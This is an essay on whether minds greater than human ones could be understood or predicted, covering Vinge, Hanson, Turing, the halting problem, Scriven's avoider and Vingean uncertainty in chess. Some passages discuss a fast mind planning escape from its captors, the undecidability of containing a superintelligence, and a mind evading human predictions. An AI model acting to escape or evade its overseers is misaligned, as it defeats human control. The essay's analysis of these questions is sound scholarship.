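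## Whether greater minds are to humans as humans are to goldfish

Zoologists can work out how fast a bat reacts to a moth partly because they are much smarter than bats. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer for whom Vinge's Principle is named, thought that minds far more capable than people would be as unknowable to people as people are to goldfish. If he was right, better theories might not help, because people would lack the concepts needed to understand them.

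### The story nobody could write

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. When he tried a story about a human who gains intelligence in a similar way, the editor John W. Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

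An author can portray an intelligent chimpanzee by giving it human thoughts, but a human far more intelligent than any author would need thoughts that no author has had. Campbell's objection applies only to what such a character thinks and the steps it takes. An author can still write that the character cured a disease in a week, without explaining how.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge extended the problem to the whole future. He predicted that technology would create minds greater than human ones within thirty years. He called this the Singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world. He reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", where their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

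Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to be superhuman. A *weakly* superhuman mind is like a human one but faster. If it ran a million times faster than its human captors, it could spend ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of their time. The captors could not keep up with it, but with a transcript and enough time they could probably follow any one of its thoughts.

A *strongly* superhuman mind would be better than a human one in some way that speed cannot provide. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not, which makes it plausible that speed cannot make up for a missing ability. But the example gives no evidence that people are missing one.

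Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds might communicate far faster than speech allows, and copy or merge parts of themselves. He described these abilities in a few sentences, and people can ask what would follow from them even though it is hard to imagine living that way. For example, two minds that can merge would have less need to bargain with each other.

### Hanson's threshold

Vinge's 1993 paper mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but not goldfish. He made the goldfish comparison elsewhere, and by 1998 his critics were arguing about it. That year, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Vinge noticed that most of his earlier critics had doubted whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human. This group objected most often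 to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the group, offered some predictions about them.

Vinge's analogy assumes that any creature is baffled by one far more intelligent than itself. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought; they do not understand snails either. People can think abstractly, so this explanation does not apply to them.

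Hanson supported this with a distinction from linguistics and computer science between restricted systems and general ones. Suppose an animal has fifty calls, each with a fixed meaning. It can convey fifty messages, and a new call adds only one more. If it could put one message inside another, as in "she thinks that he said that the food is gone", it could convey an unlimited number of messages. In Hanson's view, our ancestors made a similar change from restricted to general when they acquired language, and a greater mind would be general as ours are.

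Hanson had made a related point on the same mailing list that July in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998). He imagined using the concepts of psychology and computer science to describe a "zoo of possible minds", then asking which kinds people would want to build and which would prosper. Nobody could work out every way these minds might interact, so predictions would grow less certain as the possibilities multiplied, as predictions usually do. If the goldfish analogy holds, the problem is much worse, because people could not form the concepts to describe the minds that mattered most, and so could not include them in the zoo.

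Hanson's reply to the analogy is good because it gives a specific explanation of why goldfish fail, whereas Vinge only observes that they do. But crossing one threshold does not prove that there are no others. Chimpanzees solve many problems that goldfish cannot, yet they still do not understand tax law. Hanson could answer that chimpanzees have not crossed the threshold either, and he may be right. Even so, a creature below some further threshold might lack the concepts it needed to notice it. Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

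### What insects get right about people

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, accepted for the sake of argument that people might be like insects to a greater mind, but denied that this would leave them helpless. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so it makes little sense to ask whether they understand people. A fairer question is whether the simple model of the world that guides an insect's behaviour works when the insect meets a human.

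Simple animals can often predict some of what humans do. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, which is sensible because some people who approach butterflies want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years. None of them could predict a wedding or a war, but they anticipate enough of what people do to survive. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about a greater mind while having no idea of the full range of its thoughts.

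Finney seems right that prediction does not require understanding the whole mind, but his examples are all insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded in North America, yet it was extinct within a few decades of the settlers' arrival, probably because they ploughed and flooded the valleys where it laid its eggs. The locust's instincts did not account for farming. Finney tests whether an insect's model succeeds at the things it represents, but a model can pass that test and still leave out whatever wipes the insect out.

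The successful insects also had the help of natural selection, which fitted their instincts to the world over a huge number of generations by killing the individuals whose instincts were wrong. Humanity could not learn about a greater mind in that way, but people can notice that their model has failed and write a new one within a lifetime, which no locust can do. The insect analogy therefore supports the claim that a much simpler creature can predict some of what a complex one does, but these may not be the things the simpler creature most needs to know.

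### What Vinge conceded

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but some of his reasons drew on analogies with computer networks, which he acknowledged assumed a lot about what superhumans would be like. He also said that he found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

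He even described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's but make its decisions using the results of vastly better unconscious processing. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought companies already fit this description. In a post reprinted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he repeated the remark that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A chief executive of ordinary intelligence bases decisions on more work than any individual could do or follow. Outsiders can still predict that an airline will probably raise its fares when fuel prices rise. But companies are made up of people who communicate in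 human languages, so they are much easier to predict than a mind with no human parts would be.

Vinge was prepared to defend a milder claim to everyone, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Unlike "unknowable", "less understandable" is a comparison, and it describes progress more than minds. The claim could be true even if people predicted a great deal. Hanson found it hard to object to, and said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He then turned to Vinge's claims about how soon and how fast the change would come.

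Vinge still used the goldfish comparison in a post near the end of the discussion, where he wrote that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human. People had adapted to earlier technologies because their minds were flexible, but he expected this change to be greater in kind.

Vinge still held the stronger view ten years later. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He added that this might not matter in practice if people became more intelligent along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him at a conference in 1982 that the transition would look smooth to anyone taking part in it, and that Moravec himself intended to "ride that curve".

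Moravec's plan would change who does the predicting. If he became ten times as intelligent and then understood a greater mind, that would not show whether his unenhanced neighbours could understand it too.

### The argument from universal machines

Hanson's belief in a single threshold has some support from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He then proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other, given a description of that machine and enough tape and time. A computer that can run any program is a practical version of the universal machine.

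Some people conclude that no mind could be beyond human understanding. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. A universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
2. All thinking, however advanced, is computation.
3. A person with pencil and paper can do whatever a universal machine does.
4. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out the thinking of any mind.
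5. Anyone who can carry out a mind's thinking can understand it.
6. Therefore, people could in principle understand any mind.

Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, put the argument briefly: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He was addressing people who expected superhuman minds to arise from computer programs. Since they already believed that thinking is computation, he thought it was incoherent for them to expect a program to do something no universal machine could follow. The argument has less force against anyone who doubts that thinking is computation.

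The physicist David Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. In his view, other minds might have more speed or memory, but people can add to their own with computers. He thinks that systems often become universal in a single jump. For example, writing ever larger numbers conveniently in Roman numerals requires new symbols, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough for every whole number. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, and that a mind either has it in full or does not have it.

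### Memory, speed and lifespan

"Enough time and memory" can be far more than a person has. If a mind performs 10¹⁵ simple steps in each second of thought, a person carrying out one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce that second. If the mind's state took 10¹⁵ bits to write down, it would fill 40 billion pages at 25,000 bits a page. Eight billion people who shared the steps perfectly could finish in about a day and a half, but few calculations can be divided that way.

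Sullivan expected that people would eventually be able to understand a superhuman mind in detail, though their understanding might be obsolete by then. He compared people to an old, slow computer trying to break codes that a much faster one changes every day. A late answer would still be useful to a historian of the greater mind, but not to someone who wants to predict what it will do tomorrow.

More patience would not always solve the problem either. Michael Nielsen (1998) objected in the same thread that two machines can compute the same things but need very different resources to do it. His example was the quantum computer. Fully describing the state of 300 quantum bits generally takes 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. It is plausible, though unproven, that no ordinary computer that fits in the universe could follow such a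 machine step by step. If so, a brain could not do it either, unless brains are themselves quantum computers.

But when Hanson pressed him, Nielsen agreed that this was not the kind of incomprehensibility that mattered most. The mathematician Peter Shor had already designed a program for quantum computers in 1994. It finds the factors of large numbers, and the idea behind it is simple enough to try on the number 15.

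When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7 to the power of two is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The prime factors of 15 are the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5.

For a number with hundreds of digits, the repeating pattern is too long to find by listing remainders, so Shor's method uses a quantum computer to find it. Nobody could track the amplitudes during the computation, but Shor proved that the method works, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Nielsen hoped for a general theory that would likewise let people reason about greater minds without following every step of their thinking, much as thermodynamics describes a gas without following its molecules.

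His example of Shor's algorithm refutes both the argument that people can always follow another mind's thinking in detail and the argument that they can know nothing about a process they cannot follow. But a person designed the algorithm, and had to have a reason to expect it to work. A greater mind's thoughts may not have a summary short enough for people to find.

### Following the steps without understanding them

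Given unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out every step of a mind's thinking without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. The person receives questions in Chinese, looks up the symbols, and copies out others as the rules direct. By following every step, the person produces replies as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the questions or replies.

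Searle used the Chinese room to argue that computers do not understand anything either, and many philosophers disagree with him. A common reply is that the whole system, the person together with the rulebook, does understand Chinese. On this view, the person alone still doesn't. Someone who worked through a superhuman mind's computations by hand would be in the same position, carrying out each step without knowing what the mind was thinking about.

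Very simple systems can also be universal in Turing's sense. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Nobody thinks Rule 110 could understand quantum mechanics. People have something that it lacks, but Turing's theorem does not show what that is or that people have it without limit.

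Deutsch's version avoids this objection, since he thinks people understand things by inventing explanations and criticising them. But he needs another reason to believe human inventiveness is universal, and there is no theorem about explanation to match Turing's. He argues that claiming part of the world is beyond human explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural. That seems unfair to believers in cognitive closure such as McGinn, who may be wrong but do not appeal to the supernatural.

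A greater mind that was willing to teach could provide better evidence than any of these analogies. Hanson expected that if such minds required new concepts, someone could explain those concepts to us. If a patient teacher spent decades trying to explain one, and its human pupils never got better at the predictions it was supposed to make possible, that would count in Vinge's favour, though the teacher might not have been doing its best. If the pupils did improve, that would count against the comparison with goldfish, at least for that concept.

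## Arguments that a smarter mind's actions cannot be predicted

Vinge's goldfish comparison is about how much people could understand about a greater mind. Some writers make the narrower claim that people could not predict exactly what such a mind would do, however much they understood about it. Several of them offer proofs, and the best known starts from chess.

### Predicting the moves and playing them

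IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as it did, by making the move they expected it to make in their position. The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* makes this argument and concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

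Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the same thought into a general proof. A computer scientist, he defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
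2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence.
5. Therefore, no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The first step has to mean predicting every decision, because someone who predicts most of them can still be far less capable. If a player had a 90 percent chance of predicting each of a program's moves, the chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. One bad move can lose a game of chess, so this player might predict the program very well and still lose to it every time. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict better than chance, and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* limits the claim to predicting "all actions".

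The second step works in chess because anyone can move a piece, but in other fields a person may be able to predict an action without being able to perform it. A hospital porter who has watched a surgeon perform the same operation hundreds of times might know which artery she will clamp first, but not what she would do if something unusual happened. To match her decisions, he would have to know what she would do in every situation she might face, not just in a routine operation.

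The third step fails for simple games. Someone who knows the right strategy for tic-tac-toe plays it as well as any superintelligence could, without being as smart in other ways. Arbital therefore restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. The person may still be unable to predict a superintelligence's first move in tic-tac-toe, since all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, but the same is true of an opponent no smarter than they are.

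The proof also doesn't show how unpredictability grows. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a mind will surprise observers in proportion to how much smarter it is than they are. For a single move, his proposed measure of surprise comes to log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the observer gave that move. Suppose a beginner is watching a program play a game, and thinks all 32 legal moves in a position are equally likely. The beginner's surprise will be log₂ 32, or 5 bits, whichever move the program plays, so a program ten times as strong would surprise them no more.

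### More time, or a machine's help

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could in theory predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need over a thousand years to work out a move that took Deep Blue three minutes.

This refutes the principle only if being capable includes being fast. If it does, the patient person has predicted Deep Blue's move without becoming as capable at chess, since they would run out of time in any real game. If it doesn't, they were never less capable than Deep Blue, and the principle does not apply to them. Yampolskiy's third step therefore holds only for people who predict under the same time limits as the machine, and with that condition it is hard to dispute.

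People can get help from machines as well as extra time. Someone can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it, without getting any better at chess. The person and the copy together play as well as the original, so the principle that a predictor must be at least as capable as what it predicts still holds for the pair. People might therefore predict a more capable mind with tools that match it, although running a copy of a dangerous mind could be as risky as running the original.

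### What no program can tell about every program

Someone with a copy of a program might hope to avoid that risk by studying the code and proving what the program will do without running it. A theorem about the *halting problem*, which Turing proved in 1936, limits this hope. The problem is to determine whether a program, given a particular input, will eventually stop or run forever. In modern terms, Turing's proof goes like this:

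1. Suppose there were a program H that always gave the right answer, for any program and any input.
2. Someone could use H to write another program, D, which takes a program's code as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input, and then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own code. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever. If H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops.
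4. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every *non-trivial* property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever print the number 7.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a program that runs another program, T, and harms people if T finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program would harm people could therefore tell whether any given T finishes. Since no procedure can do that for every T, no procedure can always tell whether a program would harm people. They conclude that nobody could guarantee total containment of a superintelligence.

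The mathematics is sound, but the difficulty does not come from intelligence, since T might be a few lines long and only add numbers. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, point out that, by the same argument, no general method can tell whether a program will behave like a calculator. Engineers build reliable calculators anyway, because they only have to understand the program they are writing. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

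In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that because machines must obey the laws of physics, they almost certainly cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If he is right, a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem either. Fox also argues that we cannot in general use Rice's theorem to determine whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable for a given machine.

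Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A deterministic machine with *b* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵇ possible states. If it runs for longer than 2ᵇ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So in principle an observer could always find out whether it stops by waiting that long. But 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, so in practice the observer would usually need a faster method.

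The *busy beaver* problem shows how much people can work out with cleverer methods. The problem is to find S(*n*), the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(*n*) can solve the halting problem for all such machines by running each one for S(*n*) steps, because any machine still running after that will never stop. No single program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*.

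Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver to show how hard the containment problem is. At the time, about 40 five-state machines had not yet been shown to stop or to run forever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) later settled the question in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They listed 181,385,789 five-state machines, determined whether each one stops, and checked the whole proof by computer. They found that S(5), the most steps a five-state machine can take before stopping, is 47,176,870.

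This was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and the five-state machines are far simpler than any useful program. For six states, Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine that stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. So people can prove things about particular programs that no general method covers, but the proof may be very hard even when the program is tiny.

Alfonseca and colleagues' reply to the calculator example assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so that predicting it would include predicting every program. But a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program. As CSER points out, this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. The assumption matters for a machine that would run any code a stranger gave it and act on the result. Engineers could try to build a machine that never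 did this. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the engineers must show that they can, and that nobody yet knows how to do it for a highly intelligent system.

### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has proposed a different limit, which Yampolskiy also cites. Some processes can be predicted without following every step. For example, a million divided by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, so in a million minutes the minute hand of a clock will be 40 minutes ahead of where it is now. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting it takes at least as much work as carrying out every step. He thinks many systems with complex behaviour are like this, including some as simple as a row of black and white cells.

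If a mind were irreducible, nobody could predict its exact thoughts by a quick calculation, but someone with a faster computer could still predict them by a long one. A computer that ran twice as fast as the mind could predict an hour of its thinking in half an hour. Nobody has shown that minds are irreducible in the ways that matter to people who want to predict them, and a mind can reliably do its job even if many of its details are irreducible.

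Yampolskiy himself quotes a result by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that weakens the argument further. They studied rows of cells that Wolfram considered irreducible, and grouped neighbouring cells into blocks. In some cases, they found a simpler rule that correctly described how the blocks would change without tracking each cell. A process can therefore be irreducible in detail but predictable on a larger scale. However, they found these rules case by case, and the fact that some rows of cells have one does not guarantee that a mind does.

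### The agent that does the opposite

Turing's program D obtains a prediction of its own behaviour and then does something else. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that people and computers could do the same without anyone telling them the prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagines a predictor trying to foresee the choice of an agent whom later critics called the avoider. He assumes that:

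- The avoider chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
- Being unpredicted is worth more to the avoider than any difference in value between the options.
- The avoider knows all the information the predictor is using, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing.

Suppose a man values an evening at the theatre at 10, one at the cinema at 7, and surprising a rival at 5. If the rival's information implies that he will go to the theatre, he can work this out and go to the cinema, which the surprise makes worth 12 to him. If it implies that he will go to the cinema, he goes to the theatre, which the surprise makes worth 15. Either way the prediction is false, so Scriven concludes that the rival's information, however much there is, implies either a false prediction or none.

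The man could also toss a coin, but then his rival would guess correctly half the time. If he can work out the prediction, he avoids it every time. With *n* options, avoiding the prediction is worth *u*/*n* more to him than choosing at random, where *u* is the value of surprise. Here the difference is 2.5.

According to Scriven, a third person can predict the man by finding out what the rival expects and expecting the opposite, but only if the man does not know about the third person or does not mind being predicted by them. The man cannot evade everyone, because if one observer predicts the theatre and another the cinema, one of them will be right. In general, a person with *n* options can defeat at most *n* − 1 different predictions.

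Scriven also used self-defeating predictions to criticise a well-known result by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon had shown that pollsters can publish a correct election forecast even though some voters react to it, as with the newspaper's forecast of attendance at the festival. Scriven pointed out that this fails if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in votes. Suppose a candidate has 52 percent support, but loses 5 percentage points as soon as a forecast says she will win. If the pollsters forecast a win, she gets 47 percent and loses, and if they forecast a defeat, she keeps her 52 percent and wins.

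Scriven thought his argument applied equally to computers, since it would be easy to program one to do the opposite of what was expected. In his view, the argument shows only that a system can follow exact laws and still be unpredictable, even in principle. After such a computer had acted, someone could in principle explain exactly why it acted as it did.

### Why both cannot finish

The following year, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in this reasoning in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They agreed that the man must have enough time to reproduce his rival's calculation. But the rival must also have enough time to finish that calculation, or his failure shows only that he ran out of time. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time in the same contest.

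A simplified example with numbers shows why predicting the avoider may be impossible. The predictor has to work out everything the avoider will calculate and then draw a conclusion, so he needs more steps than she has. But the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation before choosing, so she needs more steps than he has. They can't both have more steps than the other. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the avoider has 900, he finishes and she does not, so he can predict her. If she has 1,100, he cannot finish and has to guess.

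Lewis and Richardson think Scriven's claim looks plausible because of an ambiguity. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict her, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to evade him. People can easily confuse these two claims with the claim that a predictor and an avoider could both have enough when matched against each other. Similarly, each of two people can always name a higher number than the other's last one, but they cannot both have named the higher number.

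They also consider an avoider who can calculate for an unlimited time before choosing. She would defeat any predictor whose time is limited. But if an avoider can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and if the two can't both finish, neither will ever stop calculating. They deny that anyone could calculate forever, even in principle.

This seems to be a good answer to Scriven, who wanted to show that a single agent could defeat every possible predictor. It is less helpful to people who want to predict a greater mind. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor could meet an avoider who defeats him. A mind with far more computing power than its human observers is likely to be that avoider, because it could easily reproduce their reasoning and they could not do the same. If they published their forecast, the mind could act against it without calculating anything.

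However, the mind would also need a reason to evade people's predictions. A smarter mind may have none, or may want people to know what it will do so that they can plan accordingly. Even a mind that wanted to evade prediction would need to know what information people had, so they might predict it for a while using facts about its design that it did not know they had. Scriven expected such an advantage to last only until they acted on it, and advised a predictor with secret information to save it for when the stakes were high.

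Foster and Young's proof about rational opponents has a similar limit. It covers only prediction from observed actions, so it does not apply to an observer who can also read the opponent's program, as the makers of an artificial mind might.

### Does prediction get harder as minds get smarter?

None of these arguments shows that each increase in intelligence makes a mind harder to predict. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to show this. It argues that an agent needs a good model of its surroundings to act well, so more intelligent agents have better models. To predict such an agent, an observer has to capture its model as well as its goals, and this gets harder as the model improves. An observer with a worse model than the agent's therefore cannot predict the agent accurately.

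The conclusion does not follow, because an observer has to know only the parts of the agent's model that affect the behaviour in question. A passenger can predict that a taxi driver will take her to the station without knowing the city as well as he does. Greater ability also often makes a mind more predictable on questions that people can answer themselves. Anyone who knows that seven times eight is 56 can predict an accountant's answer, but to predict the answer of a child who is learning to multiply, they would have to know which mistakes the child tends to make. The essay's argument is more plausible for questions that people cannot answer.

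The essay also considers whether a less intelligent observer could make up for having a worse model if that model were simpler or faster. It argues that this is implausible in practice, because intelligent agents will usually have been under pressure to become fast and simple too. That may be true, but the essay presents its argument as a proof by contradiction, which would have to show that the possibility is impossible rather than implausible. The essay also cites people's surprise at what new AI systems can do, for instance in creative work. This shows that people are bad at forecasting the abilities of machines that nobody has built yet, which is a different task from predicting what an existing machine will do next.

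Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no fairly simple procedure can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will stay within a set of acceptable outcomes. If there were such a procedure, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent system can do that with certainty, because what it decides depends on weighing the reasons.

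Their assumption is plausible for exact decisions. Someone who knew for certain which job offer they would accept would have nothing left to deliberate about. But the procedure only has to predict whether the decision will fall within a given set, which is often possible. A chess program whose code lets it choose only from a list of legal moves could establish in advance that its next move will be legal, and would still have to search for a good one. A safety procedure might work the same way if its makers could describe the acceptable outcomes as precisely as the rules of chess define legal moves. Nobody knows how to do that for most of the harms people worry about.

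Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument does not rule out merely probable predictions, like the ones people make about themselves all the time (for example, that they won't have ice cream for dinner). But they doubt that such predictions would be good enough when the stakes are very high, unless someone could also prove how large the error might be. They also interpret the *good regulator theorem*, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, to mean that anything that controls a system has to share its structure. On that reading, a controller for a greater mind would be about as complex as that mind, and might be just as hard to predict.

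This requirement is too strong, because what a controller has to represent depends on what it is meant to control. A thermostat can keep a room at about 20 degrees by registering only whether the room is too cold, without representing the furniture or the draughts. A fairly simple controller might be enough to keep a greater mind away from one particular switch, but one meant to keep it from ever harming anyone might have to recognise every kind of harm.

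## How outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

A weak player facing Deep Blue could not have named its next move, but could safely have bet on losing. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains such bets by imagining Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so in a given position his guess would be the same whoever was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only how he expects the game to end, and he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. That prediction allows for a vast number of final positions, but a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

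He also gives an everyday example, in which a visitor's friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. Suppose they pass ten junctions with three exits each, and she thinks each exit is equally likely. Her chance of guessing the whole route is 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Yet she is confident they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if her friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns.

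*Vingean uncertainty* is Arbital's term for this state of mind. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of their outcome.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue always has 20 legal moves, and an observer gives each a probability of 5 percent. These forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that the things the observer calls 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time. Over 40 turns the observer makes 800 forecasts, and exactly 40 come true, because Deep Blue plays one move each turn. The observer needs to know only the rules of chess to make these calibrated forecasts.

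Arbital then introduces an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue. In any position, the observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move. But Deep Blue would beat almost any amateur, while RandomBlue would lose to nearly all of them because it is only making random legal moves.

A better forecaster would produce a stronger RandomBlue. Suppose an expert rules out most bad moves, but in each position still assigns a total probability of 5 percent to moves that would lose the game, because Deep Blue might have found something clever in them. The chance that RandomBlue avoids all of these moves for 40 turns is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. Deep Blue avoids most of them because it can calculate that they lose. RandomBlue would be sure to match Deep Blue's play only if the forecaster assigned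 100 percent to Deep Blue's actual move every time.

In chess, the same beliefs about moves can go with opposite beliefs about results. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that reasoners are *logically omniscient*, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the assumption with a box containing a complicated machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the machine's design would know which chute, but a real person could study the complete design and still have no idea.

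A logically omniscient chess observer could work out the expected result from the move probabilities. She would list every possible game, multiply the probabilities of its moves (each given the moves before it), and add up the products for the games each side wins. Deep Blue and RandomBlue have the same move probabilities at every step, so they would get the same total against the same opponent. So if she expected Deep Blue to win, she would have to give good moves more probability than bad ones, and could not give them all 5 percent.

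With 20 possible moves a turn and 40 turns for each side, there are 20⁸⁰ possible games, or about 10¹⁰⁴, so no real observer can compute this sum. People instead guess the moves from their own knowledge of chess and guess the result from what they know about Deep Blue, and they have no practical way to make the two guesses consistent.

Arbital attributes the gap to people's limited ability to work out consequences. That is right for chess, where both players can see the whole board. But the gap can also arise when an agent knows facts that the observer lacks. The airport passenger can't predict her friend's turns because she has no map and doesn't know the streets, and unlimited computing power would not change that.

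### What a surprising move shows

If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should usually expect to do worse than before, but should expect to do better if RandomBlue makes the same move.

Suppose the best move an observer can find would give Deep Blue a 60 percent chance of winning. Another move seems to give away a rook. The observer thinks it is 95 percent likely to be a blunder, which would leave a 10 percent chance of winning, and 5 percent likely to start a brilliant combination, which would give a 90 percent chance. The average chance of winning after this move is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 percent. If RandomBlue plays it, the observer should lower their estimate of RandomBlue's chance of winning from 60 percent to 14 percent.

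Deep Blue plays a move only if it calculates that the move is better than every alternative. Say the combination has a 5 percent chance of working before Deep Blue moves, and that Deep Blue always plays the strange move when the combination works and plays it one time in 100 when it is a blunder. After Deep Blue plays the move, the probability that the combination works is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84 percent. If Deep Blue has a 90 percent chance of winning when the combination works and a 10 percent chance when it doesn't, its overall chance of winning rises to 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 10, or about 77 percent.

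This depends on Deep Blue making few mistakes. If it misjudged the blunder one time in ten, the same calculation would give it only a 38 percent chance of winning, and the move would be good news for its opponent. Yudkowsky contrasts the "creative" unpredictability of an intelligent player with the "noisy" unpredictability of a random one, in a line that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph. Observers need evidence of the player's skill to tell which kind they are seeing.

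### Predicting results from ratings

Chess federations collect this evidence in the form of ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

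For equal players, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If A is rated 400 points higher, it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If A is rated 800 points higher, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, A should therefore score about 91 points with the smaller lead and 99 with the larger one.

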